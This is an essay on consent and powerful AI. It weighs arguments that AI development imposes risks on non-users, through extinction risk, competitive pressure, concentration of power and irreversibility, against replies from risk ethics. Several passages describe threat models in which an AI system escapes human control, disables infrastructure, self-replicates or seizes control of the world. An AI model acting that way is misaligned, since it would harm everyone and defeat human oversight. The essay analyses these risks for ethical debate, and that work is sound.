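# Whether powerful AI can be developed without imposing its effects on people who did not consent

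## What it would mean to consent to powerful AI

Powerful AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. It includes superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Frontier developers are the few companies and state bodies that train the most capable systems of the day. A non-user of an AI system neither builds nor uses it but may still be affected by it. Nearly everyone outside the frontier developers is a non-user of at least some of these systems. For example, someone who uses a chatbot every day can be a non-user of the system that a foreign army runs. Consent matters because, without it, a system's effects on non-users can be impositions, which are significant effects or risks that people did not agree to and cannot reasonably avoid. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, illustrates the idea by contrasting people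 who live near a gas terminal, who mostly bear its dangers involuntarily, with people who eat a fatty diet, who more or less choose theirs.

Some of the people closest to powerful AI think it is near. On 1 December 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that progress would speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He was speaking at a trade conference where OpenAI and Amazon were announcing a larger partnership, so his claims should be discounted somewhat. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety research at OpenAI who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, has less reason to promote the technology. Speaking for himself, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at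 about one in three, according to a Japanese article, HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that other experts think it could come as soon as 2027, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a survey of the revised forecasts, also finds many sceptics. For now the decision to build rests largely with the developers. Altman and Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI with him, would like developers to accept a shared cap on the intelligence of their systems and to raise it only after putting protections in place, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all hold that humans should keep authority over society's future, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep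 Control of Society’s Future* (2026), but that does not settle which humans should have it.

The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in a February 2026 Daily Maverick column by Steven Boykey Sidley, says that about six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent. He adds that the top lab leaders privately expect an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance of human extinction, and are willing to take the bet. This is his account of what unnamed people believe, and Sidley offers nothing to check it against. But the objection about consent doesn't depend on those odds, because a developer who was certain of a good result would still be changing the lives of people it had not asked. Sidley wants a public vote but admits that he has no idea what question to put on the ballot.

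### Five ways AI reaches a non-user

Part of his difficulty is that "the effects of AI" covers quite different things. Each of the following imagined cases involves someone who never used the AI system.

- Accident or attack: a criminal uses an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital cancels a patient's operation.
- Changes in work and prices: translation agencies switch to AI, and a translator who works without it has to halve her fees.
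- Shifts in political and military power: one state gets far better AI than its neighbour, and the neighbour's citizens watch their government give way in a border dispute.
- Changes in shared culture and information: a family keeps chatbots out of the house, but most of the daughter's classmates learn their history from one.
- Catastrophe, up to extinction: someone uses AI to design a virus that kills millions, or a system escapes human control and disables the infrastructure that people live on.

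Some of these effects are easier to avoid than others. The translator can retrain, with some effort and expense, and the family can perhaps find another school, but nobody can move off the planet where the virus is spreading.

### Kinds of consent

Medicine has the most exact account of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines a person as giving informed consent when she is capable of deciding, understands what her doctors have disclosed and agrees voluntarily. She must also have the power to refuse. A capable adult's refusal stops a substantial intervention even if her doctors recommend it, other people would gain from it and she agreed to it last week. Only severe danger to third parties clearly changes this. Consent matters so much because it can make permissible what would otherwise be wrong. For example, Singh (2022) notes in *Consent as a Foundation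 for Responsible Autonomy* that consent is the difference between borrowing and stealing.

People can give informed consent to a gamble if they know it is one. Patients can validly join an early trial whose side effects nobody yet knows, so the fact that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do does not, on its own, make informed consent to it impossible. AI creates bigger problems for limiting consent to agreed uses and for withdrawing it later. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model can also imitate her endorsing a politician, and if she later changes her mind, removing the influence of her recordings from the model is very hard. She at least had a contract to sign, whereas a non-user usually has no dealings with the developer and so no natural occasion to be asked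 for consent.

Three other things go by the name of consent or stand in for it.

Tacit consent is agreement that a person shows by conduct. A patient who sees the needle and holds out her arm has tacitly agreed to the blood test. John Locke thought that living in a country showed consent to its government, and one could similarly argue that people who keep their phones, banks and jobs accept the AI inside them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied to Locke's followers that conduct implies consent only where the person thinks the matter depends on her choice. He compared someone who is said to consent by staying in a country to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Singh recounts the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's criticism that, if mere residence counts as agreement, those who do not consent live under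 the same rule as those who do, and the concept of consent is empty.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would give under suitable conditions. Surgeons rely on it when they operate on an unconscious stranger, since most people would want the operation and nothing suggests that she is an exception. John Rawls and John Harsanyi used a more ambitious version to assess whole societies, imagining people who choose a social order before they know their place in it. Rawls's choosers know nothing about their odds, and he argued that they would pick the order whose worst position is best. Harsanyi's choosers have an equal chance of being anyone, and pick the order with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose AI made ninety-nine people in a hundred richer and left one destitute. Rawls's choosers would compare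 the destitute person's position with the worst position in a society without AI, while Harsanyi's would give her fate a weight of one per cent. The two methods can easily lead to opposite verdicts, and neither involves asking anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) expresses doubt that the exercise helps with real risks at all, because real uncertainty is quite unlike ignorance of one's own place in society.

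Collective authorization is a decision by a legitimate public procedure, such as a referendum or an act of parliament, that binds everyone in a group, including those who disagreed. It fits the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, but this doesn't give each person a veto. Someone who loses a vote may have good reason to accept the result, but she has not consented to it in the way a patient consents to treatment. Hume made a similar distinction when discussing England's change of monarch in 1688–89, which a majority of seven hundred men decided for nearly ten million people. He accepted that most of them went along willingly, but denied that the matter had been left to their choice, because the new regime punished those who refused to submit.

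### A drug and a power station

Suppose a doctor offers a patient a new drug. The main risk is to her own body, and she can ask about it. If she refuses, the doctor doesn't give it to her, and the next patient can still have it.

Suppose a company wants to build a power station beside a town of fifty thousand people. It cannot build the station for only some residents. If one resident refuses, either her refusal stops the project for everyone else or the company builds anyway and she lives next to a hazard she rejected. She could move, but then she would lose her home because of a decision somebody else made. This veto problem explains why societies seldom ask for individual consent in such cases. A change in traffic rules can greatly alter the number of deaths, yet hardly anyone thinks each citizen must agree to it first. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, concludes that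 attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land use planning and business management have failed.

Scale is only part of the reason. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, sets it aside and still finds three differences between medicine and technology. First, people mostly agree about the aim of medicine but argue about what a technology is for. Opponents of masts for third-generation mobile phones objected both to the radiation and to the technology's purpose, which they took to be games for addicted consumers. Second, doctors test drugs under controlled conditions and restrict who may take them, so patients get a fairly uniform account of their risk. Assessors of a new technology have to assume a great deal about how people will use it and what might go wrong, and their answers differ with their assumptions. Third, a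 patient who walks into a clinic has already accepted the premises of medicine, while someone living near a chemical factory has accepted nothing comparable. Asveld concludes that technology needs a more extensive procedure than medicine, with more debate about aims, and that the individual's verdict should be less decisive. She takes both practices as they are and leaves open whether respect for autonomy would require them to change.

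Powerful AI has all three of her features in a strong form. People disagree about whether anyone should build it, forecasters disagree about how dangerous it is, and most non-users never chose to be involved. Medical ethics requires the most robust consent when an intervention is risky, high in impact and controversial, and when the practitioner has conflicting interests and little supervision. Much of that description fits a company racing to build superintelligence. The medical analogy therefore gives strong reasons to want people's consent to powerful AI, even though nobody knows how to get it in this kind of case.

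### Three distinctions

Developing a system means training and testing it, and deploying it means using it or letting others use it. Sidley's complaint is about deployment, since no referendum preceded the release of these systems into billions of lives. But development can also affect people who did not consent, because thieves can copy a trained system, the system can act outside its test environment, and news of it can push a rival to hurry. Christiano's proposed pause applies to research that makes AI more capable, whether or not anyone releases the result. According to HeadTopics, his reason is that leaks and the race between the United States and China could leave people unable to stop even after they notice the danger.

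Being affected is also different from being wronged. When a bakery opens across the street from an old one, the old baker loses customers, but few would say the newcomer needed his permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of consent gives a graver example, in which a patient who refuses to wait in line for an organ has a great deal at stake but no right to the organ meant for someone ahead of him. Conversely, a doctor who carries out a safe but intimate examination without permission wrongs the patient even if no injury follows. The translator's lost income therefore does not settle whether an AI company owed her anything. Showing that it did requires naming a right the company infringed, or an unfairness in how it distributed the gains and losses. That is easy to do for the victims of the virus but much harder for the translator.

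Imposing a risk of harm is also different from causing harm. Someone who throws a brick off a tall building without looking and hits nobody has harmed no one, but most people would still blame him. Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm can be and still violate a person's rights. If any increase in risk violates rights, nobody may drive a car in a town where anyone else lives, but if no increase does, the brick-thrower did not wrong the people below. Philosophers usually answer that people have a right against risk that other considerations can sometimes override, but they then have to explain when. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thinks philosophers have looked for that explanation in the nature of rights when they should have looked at the nature of risk.

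This matters for AI because extinction is so far only a risk. If its probability were one in a thousand, an invented figure, the average toll among eight billion people would be eight million deaths, even though nobody would die in 999 cases out of a thousand. People disagree about whether the average is the right measure. A cautious person might prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death to a one-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths, even though the first has twice the expected toll, because she wants above all to avoid the larger disaster.

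### The question in two parts

The first question is whether developers can confine the effects of powerful AI to people who agree to them. If they cannot, the second is what could justify imposing those effects on everyone else.

Whether the effects of powerful AI can be confined to people who consented depends mostly on how the technology behaves, who can get hold of it and how the rest of the world responds. The answer may differ for the translator, the hospital patient and the victims of the virus, and the question applies to development as well as release. Whether imposing those effects on people who did not consent can be justified is a moral and political question. A justification might appeal to the size of the benefits, a fair exchange of risks or a public decision, and one that is good enough for cheaper translation might be far too weak for a chance of extinction.

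## The case that powerful AI imposes on everyone

Some critics of AI development think that nobody, however careful, can build powerful AI without imposing on everyone else. They have four main arguments: that a catastrophe would also kill the people who refused AI, that competition forces people to use AI, that AI gives its owners power over others, and that people who change their minds later will be too late. Anyone who rejects one of these arguments can still accept the others. Many of these critics write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly the same thing as powerful AI.

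### Shared lethal risk

If an AI system wipes out humanity, it will kill the people who opposed building it along with those who built it. A developer who takes a serious chance of this without their agreement is therefore imposing a risk on them, even if nothing goes wrong. The argument depends on three premises: the chance is large enough to matter, refusing to use AI gives no protection from it, and most people have not agreed to take it. Few people would dispute the last two.

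In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. He asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A passenger with forty years left to live would give up almost five months of expected life to save five minutes, so she says no.

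Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The passengers know their odds, whereas nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The driver is risking four lives, and Altman eight billion. The driver also asks the passengers first, while Altman does not ask the people he puts at risk. The second difference is less clearly a reason for restraint because, as Häggström accepts, a useful AI model would also do far more good than a slightly quicker taxi ride. Humanity has survived the release of GPT-5, but this doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, since a driver who jumps the bridge will also usually survive.

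Häggström finds a precedent in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, but their report still called further work on it "highly desirable". Häggström's reference list dates the report to 1946, after the test, but the report suggests that some doubt remained when the project went ahead. The rest of the world had no say. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who ran the test did not know it. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research, but the company released the model anyway.

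Imposing powerful AI on people without their consent would be objectionable even if the result were good. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 post on the AI risk forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a stranger who grabs the short-sighted author in an alley, drugs them and performs laser eye surgery. Even if the surgery succeeds, the stranger has taken away the author's choice.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply a similar argument to people who want to hurry superintelligence because it might cure the dying. As far as they know, nobody has asked sick people whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for the chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families and countrymen either. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the gamble is bad for the patients, because they expect a rushed superintelligence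 to kill the patients too. They would rather pursue ordinary medical research, specialized AI and the preservation of brains for later revival, though the last is very speculative. Delay also raises a consent problem, because nobody has asked the patients whether they agree to wait.

Some people who have worked in the industry share the worry. The Tribune's editorial *AI eye-opener* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and had also worked at OpenAI, says the leading companies are "gambling with our lives". It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, admits the company does not yet know how to align superintelligent systems with human interests.

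The most disputable premise is that the chance is large enough to matter. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and nobody needs the world's permission to do that. The argument therefore needs an estimate of the risk and a threshold above which a risk counts as an imposition. The published estimates are high, but they are personal judgements. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, and Häggström reports that Dario Amodei has given a range of 10–25%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion can reject the argument without disputing its other premises.

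The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in order to continue developing AI. His own is 2%. Suppose Altman's were also 2% and his neighbour's were one in a million. Altman could not act on his limit without exposing her to more risk than she accepts. Häggström adds that a developer who allowed a 2% risk for each new model, instead of for AI development as a whole, would soon far exceed 2% in total. If the risks were independent, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

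### Competition

People can also lose the option of refusing AI even when no one puts their lives at risk. Suppose illustrators each make one picture a day and sell it for 100, and a new AI tool lets them make two. The first illustrator to use it earns 200 a day, but as others follow, more pictures reach the market and the price falls to 60. An illustrator who refuses the tool then earns 60 a day instead of 100.

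| Price of a picture | Daily income with the tool | Daily income without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 45 | 90 | 45 |

An illustrator who refuses the tool now earns 60 instead of 100, while rivals who use it earn 120. The tool would double her income at any picture price, so she is better off using it whatever the others do. But if the price of a picture falls to 45, all the illustrators earn less than they did before the tool existed. These invented figures leave out the cost of the tool, which is worth buying only if it costs less per day than the price of one picture. They also leave out the benefit to buyers, who get cheaper pictures whether or not they use AI themselves.

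The argument assumes that AI gives its users a large advantage and that the people who refuse it have to compete with them. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of an online book, says this is already happening. Students feel pressure to use AI because their classmates do, and artists and programmers feel it because rivals who use AI will undercut them if they don't. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* makes the same point about the internet, which people could easily do without in 1990, but by 2023 someone without it would have had trouble finding a job, a house or a date.

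Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to firms and states. In their view, competition eventually displaces those that resist relying on AI. They expect firms that keep people in charge of investments and suppliers to lose to firms that hand these decisions to faster AI systems, and states that rely on people for defence and administration to fall behind states that rely on AI.

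Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, so firms need people as customers and workers. Governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and a government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Some states that rely on oil revenue already behave a bit like this. Solving one problem could also worsen another. For example, if a government supported everyone who had lost a job, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly extinction, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities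 or a plot among AI systems.

This outcome can happen without anyone choosing it. A manager who replaces a planner with AI may only want to keep her firm alive, and an official who automates a tax office may only want to save money. AI developers often cite competition too, arguing that if they don't build a system, someone else will. Häggström thinks this explains their conduct but does not excuse it.

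The weakest step in the argument is the one from the pressure to the loss of human control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the process but omit feedback that would slow it. People notice what is happening to them and organize against it, and he expects that even the approach of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict. The journalist Sigal Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1*, also rejects the idea that nobody can stop a technology. Scientists have not cloned humans, biologists agreed to a moratorium on some genetic experiments in the 1970s, and a 1967 treaty bars states from storing nuclear weapons in space.

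Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. This may happen, but it doesn't show that the companies would always win. Jedlička and Samuel give good reasons to doubt that the process must run to completion. Their reasons apply less to the illustrator, because Samuel's examples all involve many people or states holding back together. If she alone refuses the tool, the price of a picture stays at 60. But she may have lost income without anyone wronging her, like the baker who lost customers to a new rival.

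### Power

Critics think powerful AI could be dangerous even if developers solve the technical problem and AI systems do exactly what their owners want, because other people would have to live with what the owners want.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Today, a president who loses an election and orders the army to keep him in office needs thousands of soldiers to obey him, and he will fail if enough of them refuse. If he had an army of obedient machines, he would need only the few people who control them. An obedient AI workforce cannot mutiny, go on strike or leak documents to a newspaper.

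The argument assumes that AI can replace most of the people a ruler or company now depends on, that it will obey its owner, and that the owner wants things others would reject. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) asks readers to imagine AI trained to perfectly obey a dictator, a military commander or a profit-seeking corporation. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* goes further, treating AI companies' decision to build superintelligence without permission as already tyrannical. Borders may give little protection. Steven Boykey Sidley writes in Daily Maverick that a Roman emperor could not influence what a merchant in China thought, whereas the owner of a modern online platform can reach people on every continent.

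*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* considers several possible owners of AGI. An authoritarian state might want to rule by force, a corporation might write rules that mostly protect its profits, and an ideologue might impose their favourite values on everyone. Even someone who sincerely wanted people to be free could have blind spots. The paper identifies only one clearly lucky case, in which a well-meaning creator somehow finds rules that suit nearly everybody.

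The post then describes a thought experiment in which a developer is about to release such a system. Each of the world's eight billion people comes in, hears an explanation and receives a gun, and can stop the release only by shooting the developer. The author guesses that the developer would be dead before the hundredth visitor. But even if only one visitor in a hundred were willing to shoot, the developer would have about a 37% chance of surviving the first hundred and almost no chance of surviving the first thousand. Because the experiment gives everyone a veto, it shows only that some people would object very strongly, and most people might not object.

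According to the post, governments that expect a rival's AI to end their way of life have a reason to strike first, even if the AI is fully under control. Keep The Future Human similarly argues that a rival state would see an uncontrolled AI as a threat to everyone and a controlled one as a threat to its owner's adversaries, so in either case it would want to seize or destroy the AI. The conflict could start with sabotage and end in a war between nuclear powers, which would also kill people in countries that had no part in the race.

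The biggest doubt about this argument is whether one owner would get far enough ahead. A reply below the post points out that if Google built an AI that did only what Google wanted, someone else could sell one that did what the customer wanted. If many parties had similar systems, none could easily dictate to the rest. In a discussion of *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, a critic raises a related problem with the case for striking first. Some people believe both that no state could easily use AI to stop all others from developing it and that the first state to attack with AI would win. These beliefs conflict, because a state that could win outright could also stop the others.

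That objection is weaker when a state bombs a data centre only to slow its rival down. It also gives little reason for reassurance to the voters in the example of the president, because he needs only enough obedient machines to overpower his own citizens, not better AI than other countries have.

### Irreversibility

Consent usually includes the right to change one's mind, but that right means little if the effects continue anyway. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, gives the example of someone who uses a software assistant to arrange a contractor's visit and then cancels. The screen shows that the task has stopped, but the work order has already reached the contractor's system.

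With powerful AI, the equivalent of that work order might be impossible to recall. Extinction is the obvious case, but skills can disappear too. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in abilities that AI may soon replace. In a country where students expect AI to read every X-ray within ten years, for example, hardly any might train as radiologists. If patients later decided they wanted human doctors, hospitals would have almost nobody to hire, and training new radiologists would take years. The patients might also have less influence by then, if their government no longer needed their taxes.

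On this argument, a trial period cannot replace consent, because some people who refuse at the end of it will not get their old situation back. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has expressed a similar worry, though his company is building the technology. Common Dreams reports that in 2026 he warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and said the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to it. He also wants the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable.

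This argument is weakest where it treats changes that are hard to reverse as impossible to reverse. Keep The Future Human predicts that people will be no more able to turn off AI systems than they are to turn off oil companies, social media, the internet or capitalism. But governments tax and regulate all of these, sometimes heavily, so people can change a system a great deal without being able to switch it off. The country without radiologists could train new ones, at some cost. An irreversible change isn't necessarily bad, either. Nobody can undo the invention of writing, and few people would want to. The fourth argument therefore depends on the other three to show that there is something worth reversing, and mainly makes them more urgent.

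### Does using AI amount to consent?

One reply to all four arguments is that people have already consented by choosing to use AI. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. Samuel gives three reasons why using it does not amount to consent.

She first argues that users are poorly informed. She doubts, for example, that many of them know how much energy these systems consume. But people buy cars and plane tickets without knowing such things, and we still say they agreed to the purchase. Ignorance matters more when it concerns something that would change users' decisions, such as a real chance that the company's later products will kill them.

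Samuel also thinks that many users are under pressure. She is on the social network X only because it is important for her work as a journalist. Pressure does not always cancel consent, since most people take jobs because they need the money. But the pressure on the illustrator comes from the spread of the tool she is supposed to have accepted. Her choice to earn 120 a day with the tool rather than 60 without it is weak evidence that she wanted the tool to exist, because she might well have preferred to keep earning 100.

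Her third answer is the most convincing. Agreeing to use one AI system is not agreeing to the project of building AGI, just as, in an example from the Prindle Institute, lending someone a car for an errand does not authorize other trips. A student who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar has agreed only to that. If she pays for it, she helps fund whatever the company builds next and perhaps shares some responsibility for it. But she has no authority to accept the risk for her grandmother, who has never used a chatbot. Even if a billion people had knowingly agreed to developing superintelligence, about seven billion others would not have.

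### Which arguments need superintelligence

Some people who object to the AI companies' plans don't believe in superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses the idea but still wants outside intervention, because he thinks pursuing it makes the companies behave unreasonably. A sceptic like him can accept much of the case that powerful AI imposes on everyone.

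The competition argument assumes the least about how capable AI is. The illustrator's income falls because of a tool that doubles her rivals' output, and such a tool is far short of superintelligence. The later stages of *Gradual Disempowerment* require AI that does most human work better or more cheaply than people do, but it does not have to be far smarter than the smartest people. The irreversibility argument does not always require superintelligence either, because the radiologists could disappear as a result of a specialized system that only reads X-rays.

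In the power argument, how capable the AI must be depends on whom its owner wants to control. A government can watch its own citizens with fairly modest AI, but it would need capable robots to replace its soldiers. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* claims that even human-level AI could give a country an almost entirely robotic army and perhaps a shield against nuclear attack, which would be enough to frighten its rivals. Imposing one set of values on the whole world would probably take a much larger lead, and superintelligence is the most plausible way to get one.

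The argument from shared lethal risk is the one that depends most on superintelligence, at least when the danger is an AI takeover. Häggström's version requires machines vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control of the world. A weaker system could still help a person kill on a large scale. According to The Progressive, researchers have already used generative AI to design complete genomes and have made working viruses from them, though these infect only bacteria. A virus that infected humans could kill people who had refused all contact with AI. Some of them might survive by staying at home until a vaccine arrived, but a hostile superintelligence would probably not leave them that option.

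## The case that individual consent is the wrong test

Building powerful AI isn't necessarily wrong even if, as critics argue, it would impose on everyone. People expose one another to risks all the time without asking, and society could hardly function if nobody did. Some philosophers conclude that individual consent is the wrong test for large projects. They have proposed other tests, under which ordinary life could go on but a taxi driver would still be wrong to risk his passengers' lives to save five minutes.

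### The veto problem

In the power station example, the company either lets one resident's refusal stop the project or builds over her objection. Hansson doesn't think a compromise can resolve this dilemma and preserve informed consent. As Häggström recounts, Hansson would not use that term for a procedure that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". If a referendum approved the station by nine to one, the tenth who voted against it would still not have consented.

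Hansson also objects that planners often cannot say precisely whom a project will affect, so they don't know whom to ask. More importantly, in his view, a request for consent presents people with a finished proposal when they may have wanted a say in what was proposed. Suppose an AI company asked everyone on Earth for permission to release a general-purpose system. Someone who wanted a system that only designs medicines could veto the release, but that wouldn't get her the medicines.

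Häggström thinks the closest parallel to superhuman AI in the literature may be geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines for geoengineering, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects wherever possible, and ideally get their informed consent in advance. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, thinks it is practically impossible to get this consent from everyone. The climate affects people all over the world, including people not yet born, who cannot consent. Scientists could tell living people little about what they were agreeing to. People would also have to live with the altered climate even if they refused, so it is hard to see how their agreement could be voluntary.

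The same obstacles apply to superintelligence. Wong adds that a legitimate institution can make illegitimate decisions. If only explicit consent makes a decision legitimate, an AI regulator that everyone had approved would still need the consent of eight billion people for each new decision.

Wong still supports consent, but he argues that the demand for everyone's explicit agreement comes from one particular ideal of democracy, which people can reasonably dispute. He considers implied and hypothetical consent as alternatives. He also mentions proposals by Varelius and others for a group to consent as a whole, but notes that philosophers still disagree about what would justify this. Under group consent, a member who objects would be no better off than the outvoted tenth of the town. Even *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* concedes that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every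 invention. It asks inventors at least to think hard before they change the world for everyone.

### Driving and industrialization

A rule against putting anyone at risk without their permission would ban cars, buses and ambulances. It would even ban lighting a stove at home, because the fire could spread to a neighbour's house. The rule would also forbid superintelligence, but since it forbids so many ordinary activities, it can't explain what is wrong with superintelligence in particular.

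Requiring individual consent would also have forbidden most of modern history. Häggström accepts that if everyone had a veto, the technological progress that has made the world so much richer would stop. A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* objects that the post's basic argument applies to any technology that changes the world, including industrialization. The commenter grants that it might in some sense be right to call industrialization an act of aggression, but suspects that treating it as one would have been counterproductive, because technological progress has been one of the main reasons people's lives have improved. The commenter also values a society in which people can build and sell what they like within the law.

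Handloom weavers did not agree to the power loom, though most of their descendants are glad to have cheap clothes. That benefit doesn't compensate the weavers, so a change can be good overall and still wrong some of the people who lived through it.

In response, one commenter is tempted to accept the conclusion and say that industrialization should have gone more slowly too. The commenter argues that it turned out well partly by luck, since somebody might have invented a device that let a small group destroy the world, or populations might have grown fast enough to use up the gains. The commenter also asks why people shouldn't accept a general slowdown if it would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe from 20% to 10%, or even to 1%. The post's author replies that industrial societies needed educated workers and consumers, so the pursuit of profit also made ordinary people better off.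 AGI could break that connection, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which case earlier technology would be a poor guide to what comes next.

The commenter who raised industrialization also sees two important differences between it and AGI. The main one is that armies and police forces will need AI to keep up with rivals and criminals who use it. If AI is unsuitable for that work, for example because developers cannot align it and automated forces might stage a coup, the commenter thinks nobody should develop it. The other difference is speed. Older technologies developed over decades or centuries, so a 10% slowdown could have delayed some of them by a lifetime. If AI goes from unimportant to world-changing in ten years, the same slowdown delays its benefits by about a year and gives legislators more time to adapt. The commenter thinks small improvements in governance could easily justify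 a six-month delay, but only catastrophic or irreversible harms could justify a ten-year delay. The example of industrialization therefore shows that lack of consent does not by itself condemn a technology, but it gives little support to building AI as fast as possible.

### Ignoring small risks

A theory that permits some risks without consent has to specify which ones. The simplest method is to ignore every risk below some threshold. Häggström would not object to a taxi driver's manoeuvre that had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, and he thinks a new AI model with the same chance of ending civilization would hardly be worth worrying about.

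Deciding how far above 10⁻³⁰ to set the threshold is much harder. A one-in-a-million chance of death is small for any one person, and many people accept a greater risk to go on holiday. But if a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which Häggström thinks is a great many for a single product. If a factory exposed each person in a village of a thousand to the same risk, the expected toll would be one thousandth of a death. A threshold based only on individual risk treats the factory and the AI model alike.

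Häggström takes the 8,000 deaths seriously but does not think they settle the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd results. If the calculation also includes the 10¹⁶ people who, on one conservative estimate, might live on Earth in the future, the one-in-a-million risk has an expected toll of ten billion deaths, more than the number of people alive. Some estimates that assume humans will settle other galaxies are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk comes to trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to start a global catastrophe, so anyone who took these calculations literally would have to give up driving and stay at home.

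Scott Aaronson's limit of 2% is far higher. He defends it by arguing that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save people from them. A 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths, so his defense depends heavily on how large those threats are and how much AI would reduce them.

A threshold also has to cover the right period. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, the total risk would pass 50% at the 35th release. To keep the total risk of 35 releases within 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. Both figures assume that the risks are independent, which they may not be. A series of harmless releases might show that the developers' methods work, or each new model might be more dangerous than the last. In either case, the limit has to cover all developers together, because one company's caution adds little safety if its rivals have already used up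 the 2%. Häggström thinks the burden of proof is on developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release anything.

### Paying for the risk

Robert Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others if they compensate anyone they harm. This works reasonably well for a translator who has to halve her fees after agencies switch to AI. A government could tax AI companies to replace her lost income. She might still miss the work, but she would not be poorer because of a technology she never chose.

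Compensation is much less helpful when the harm is death. If an AI-designed virus kills someone, the company can compensate his family but not him. If a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay or receive compensation. Nozick also saw that people would live in fear if they knew that anyone could injure them and pay for it afterwards, and compensating the eventual victims would not help everyone else who had been afraid.

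A company could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose the price were a million dollars for each expected death, an invented and fairly low figure. For a 2% risk of death, each person would get $20,000, and the total for eight billion people would be $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. AI companies may now be imposing a risk of that size without paying anyone for it. Payment also brings back the veto problem, because anyone who can name their own price can ask for more money than exists. An authority could set the price, but it would then be forcing the deal on everyone who would have refused.

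### Exchanging risks fairly

Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian runs a risk from other people's cars, but she also gets deliveries, buses and ambulances, and when she drives she imposes a similar risk on others. Drivers therefore don't need her permission for each trip. A drunk driver does wrong because he imposes much more than his share of the risk.

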